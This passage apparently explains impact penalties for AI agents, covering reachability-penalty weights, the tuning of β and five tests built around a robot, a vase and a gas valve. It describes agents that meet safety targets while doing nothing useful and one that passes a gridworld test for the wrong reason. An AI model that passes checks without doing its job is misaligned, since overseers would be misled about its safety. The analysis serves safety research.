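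Suppose the robot in the welding job faces a new copy of the room every day, each plan counts as one action, and breaking the vase is the only violation. If the designer applies the same update rule to the reachability penalty with a target of 5%, β settles near the value at which the robot stops breaking the vase.

| Reference list | β settles near | 19 days in 20 | 1 day in 20 | Average reward per day |
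|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state, uniform weights | 8.4 | Does nothing | Breaks the vase | 0.35 |
| Gas dropped, valve states merged | 6 | Takes the detour | Breaks the vase | 4.15 |

Both robots meet the 5% target, but one is nearly useless. The guarantee limits how often harm occurs but doesn't ensure that the agent will do its job.

It also works less well for disasters. As long as α is above 0, β keeps falling after safe actions until a violation pushes it up again, but filling a room with gas is unacceptable even once. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring for those separately. A designer using the method in the room example would still need weights that rule out releasing the gas at any β the controller might reach.

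### Five tests for the weights

Krakovna told AXRP that one way her research could do harm was by creating a false sense of security. Designers might trust a penalty that seems to work and leave out other safeguards, only to find that it misses something important. She wanted more test cases to catch such problems. Five simple ones test the list of states and its weights:

| Test | Example in the room | Expected result |
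|---|---|---|
| Split a state in two | Record two patterns of shards instead of one | No penalty changes |
| Make a disaster unreachable | Weld the valve | A much lower penalty than for causing the disaster |
| Change only dropped states | Break the vase after the room fills with gas | No penalty, and nobody minds the change |
| Remove the task reward | Give the robot nothing to do | The robot does nothing |
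| Vary the weights within their uncertainty | Try the lowest and highest plausible weights for the vase | The robot behaves the same way |

Uniform weights fail the first test, because recording a second shard pattern raises the penalty for breaking the vase from 0.5 to 0.67. Splitting the broken vase's original weight between the two patterns raises the penalty even more, to 0.75. The intact vase keeps its weight of 0.5 and each pattern gets 0.25, so a robot that breaks the vase into one pattern loses access to both the intact vase and the other pattern. The penalty stays at 0.5 only if both patterns belong to one entry.

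Uniform weights also fail the second test, while the list with gas dropped and the valve states merged passes it.

A person has to judge the third test, because the formula gives a penalty of 0 whether or not the change matters. If the owner would want someone in a gas mask to rescue the vase, the designer should put some gas-filled states back on the list with a small weight.

The fourth test is Krakovna's criterion for interference. Uniform weights pass it in the room, so the test is of little use for judging weights. The host of AXRP pointed out that the criterion specifies only the best behaviour when there is no task, and doesn't rank the alternatives. That ranking matters once the agent has a task. The merged list also passes, but only barely, because welding has no penalty and a robot with no task is indifferent between welding the valve and leaving it alone. A small penalty for each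 action would break the tie.

For the fifth test, suppose people's answers put the weight of an intact vase somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4, with the rest on clean air. The robot should take the detour when welding the valve, but should still break the vase if that is the only way to put out a fire and putting it out is worth 10. It will take the detour only if the vase's weight times β is above 3, and will break the vase to put out the fire only if that product is below 10. So β must be above 30 if the weight is 0.1 and below 25 if the weight is 0.4, and no single β works for the whole range. If a few more questions narrow the range to between 0.15 and 0.4, any β between 20 and 25 works.

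The four gridworlds that Krakovna and colleagues used cover only the fourth test on this list, and only roughly. The closest match is the Sushi world, where both routes to the goal take the same number of steps and the task gives the agent no reason to touch the sushi. But an agent can pass it for the wrong reason. The agent with the older penalty for losing access to the starting state passed only because that state was out of reach whatever it did, as in the Box world.

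SafeLife could help with the third test, because it measures damage to green and yellow patterns separately. A designer could leave one colour out of the penalty and see how much the agent damages patterns of that colour.
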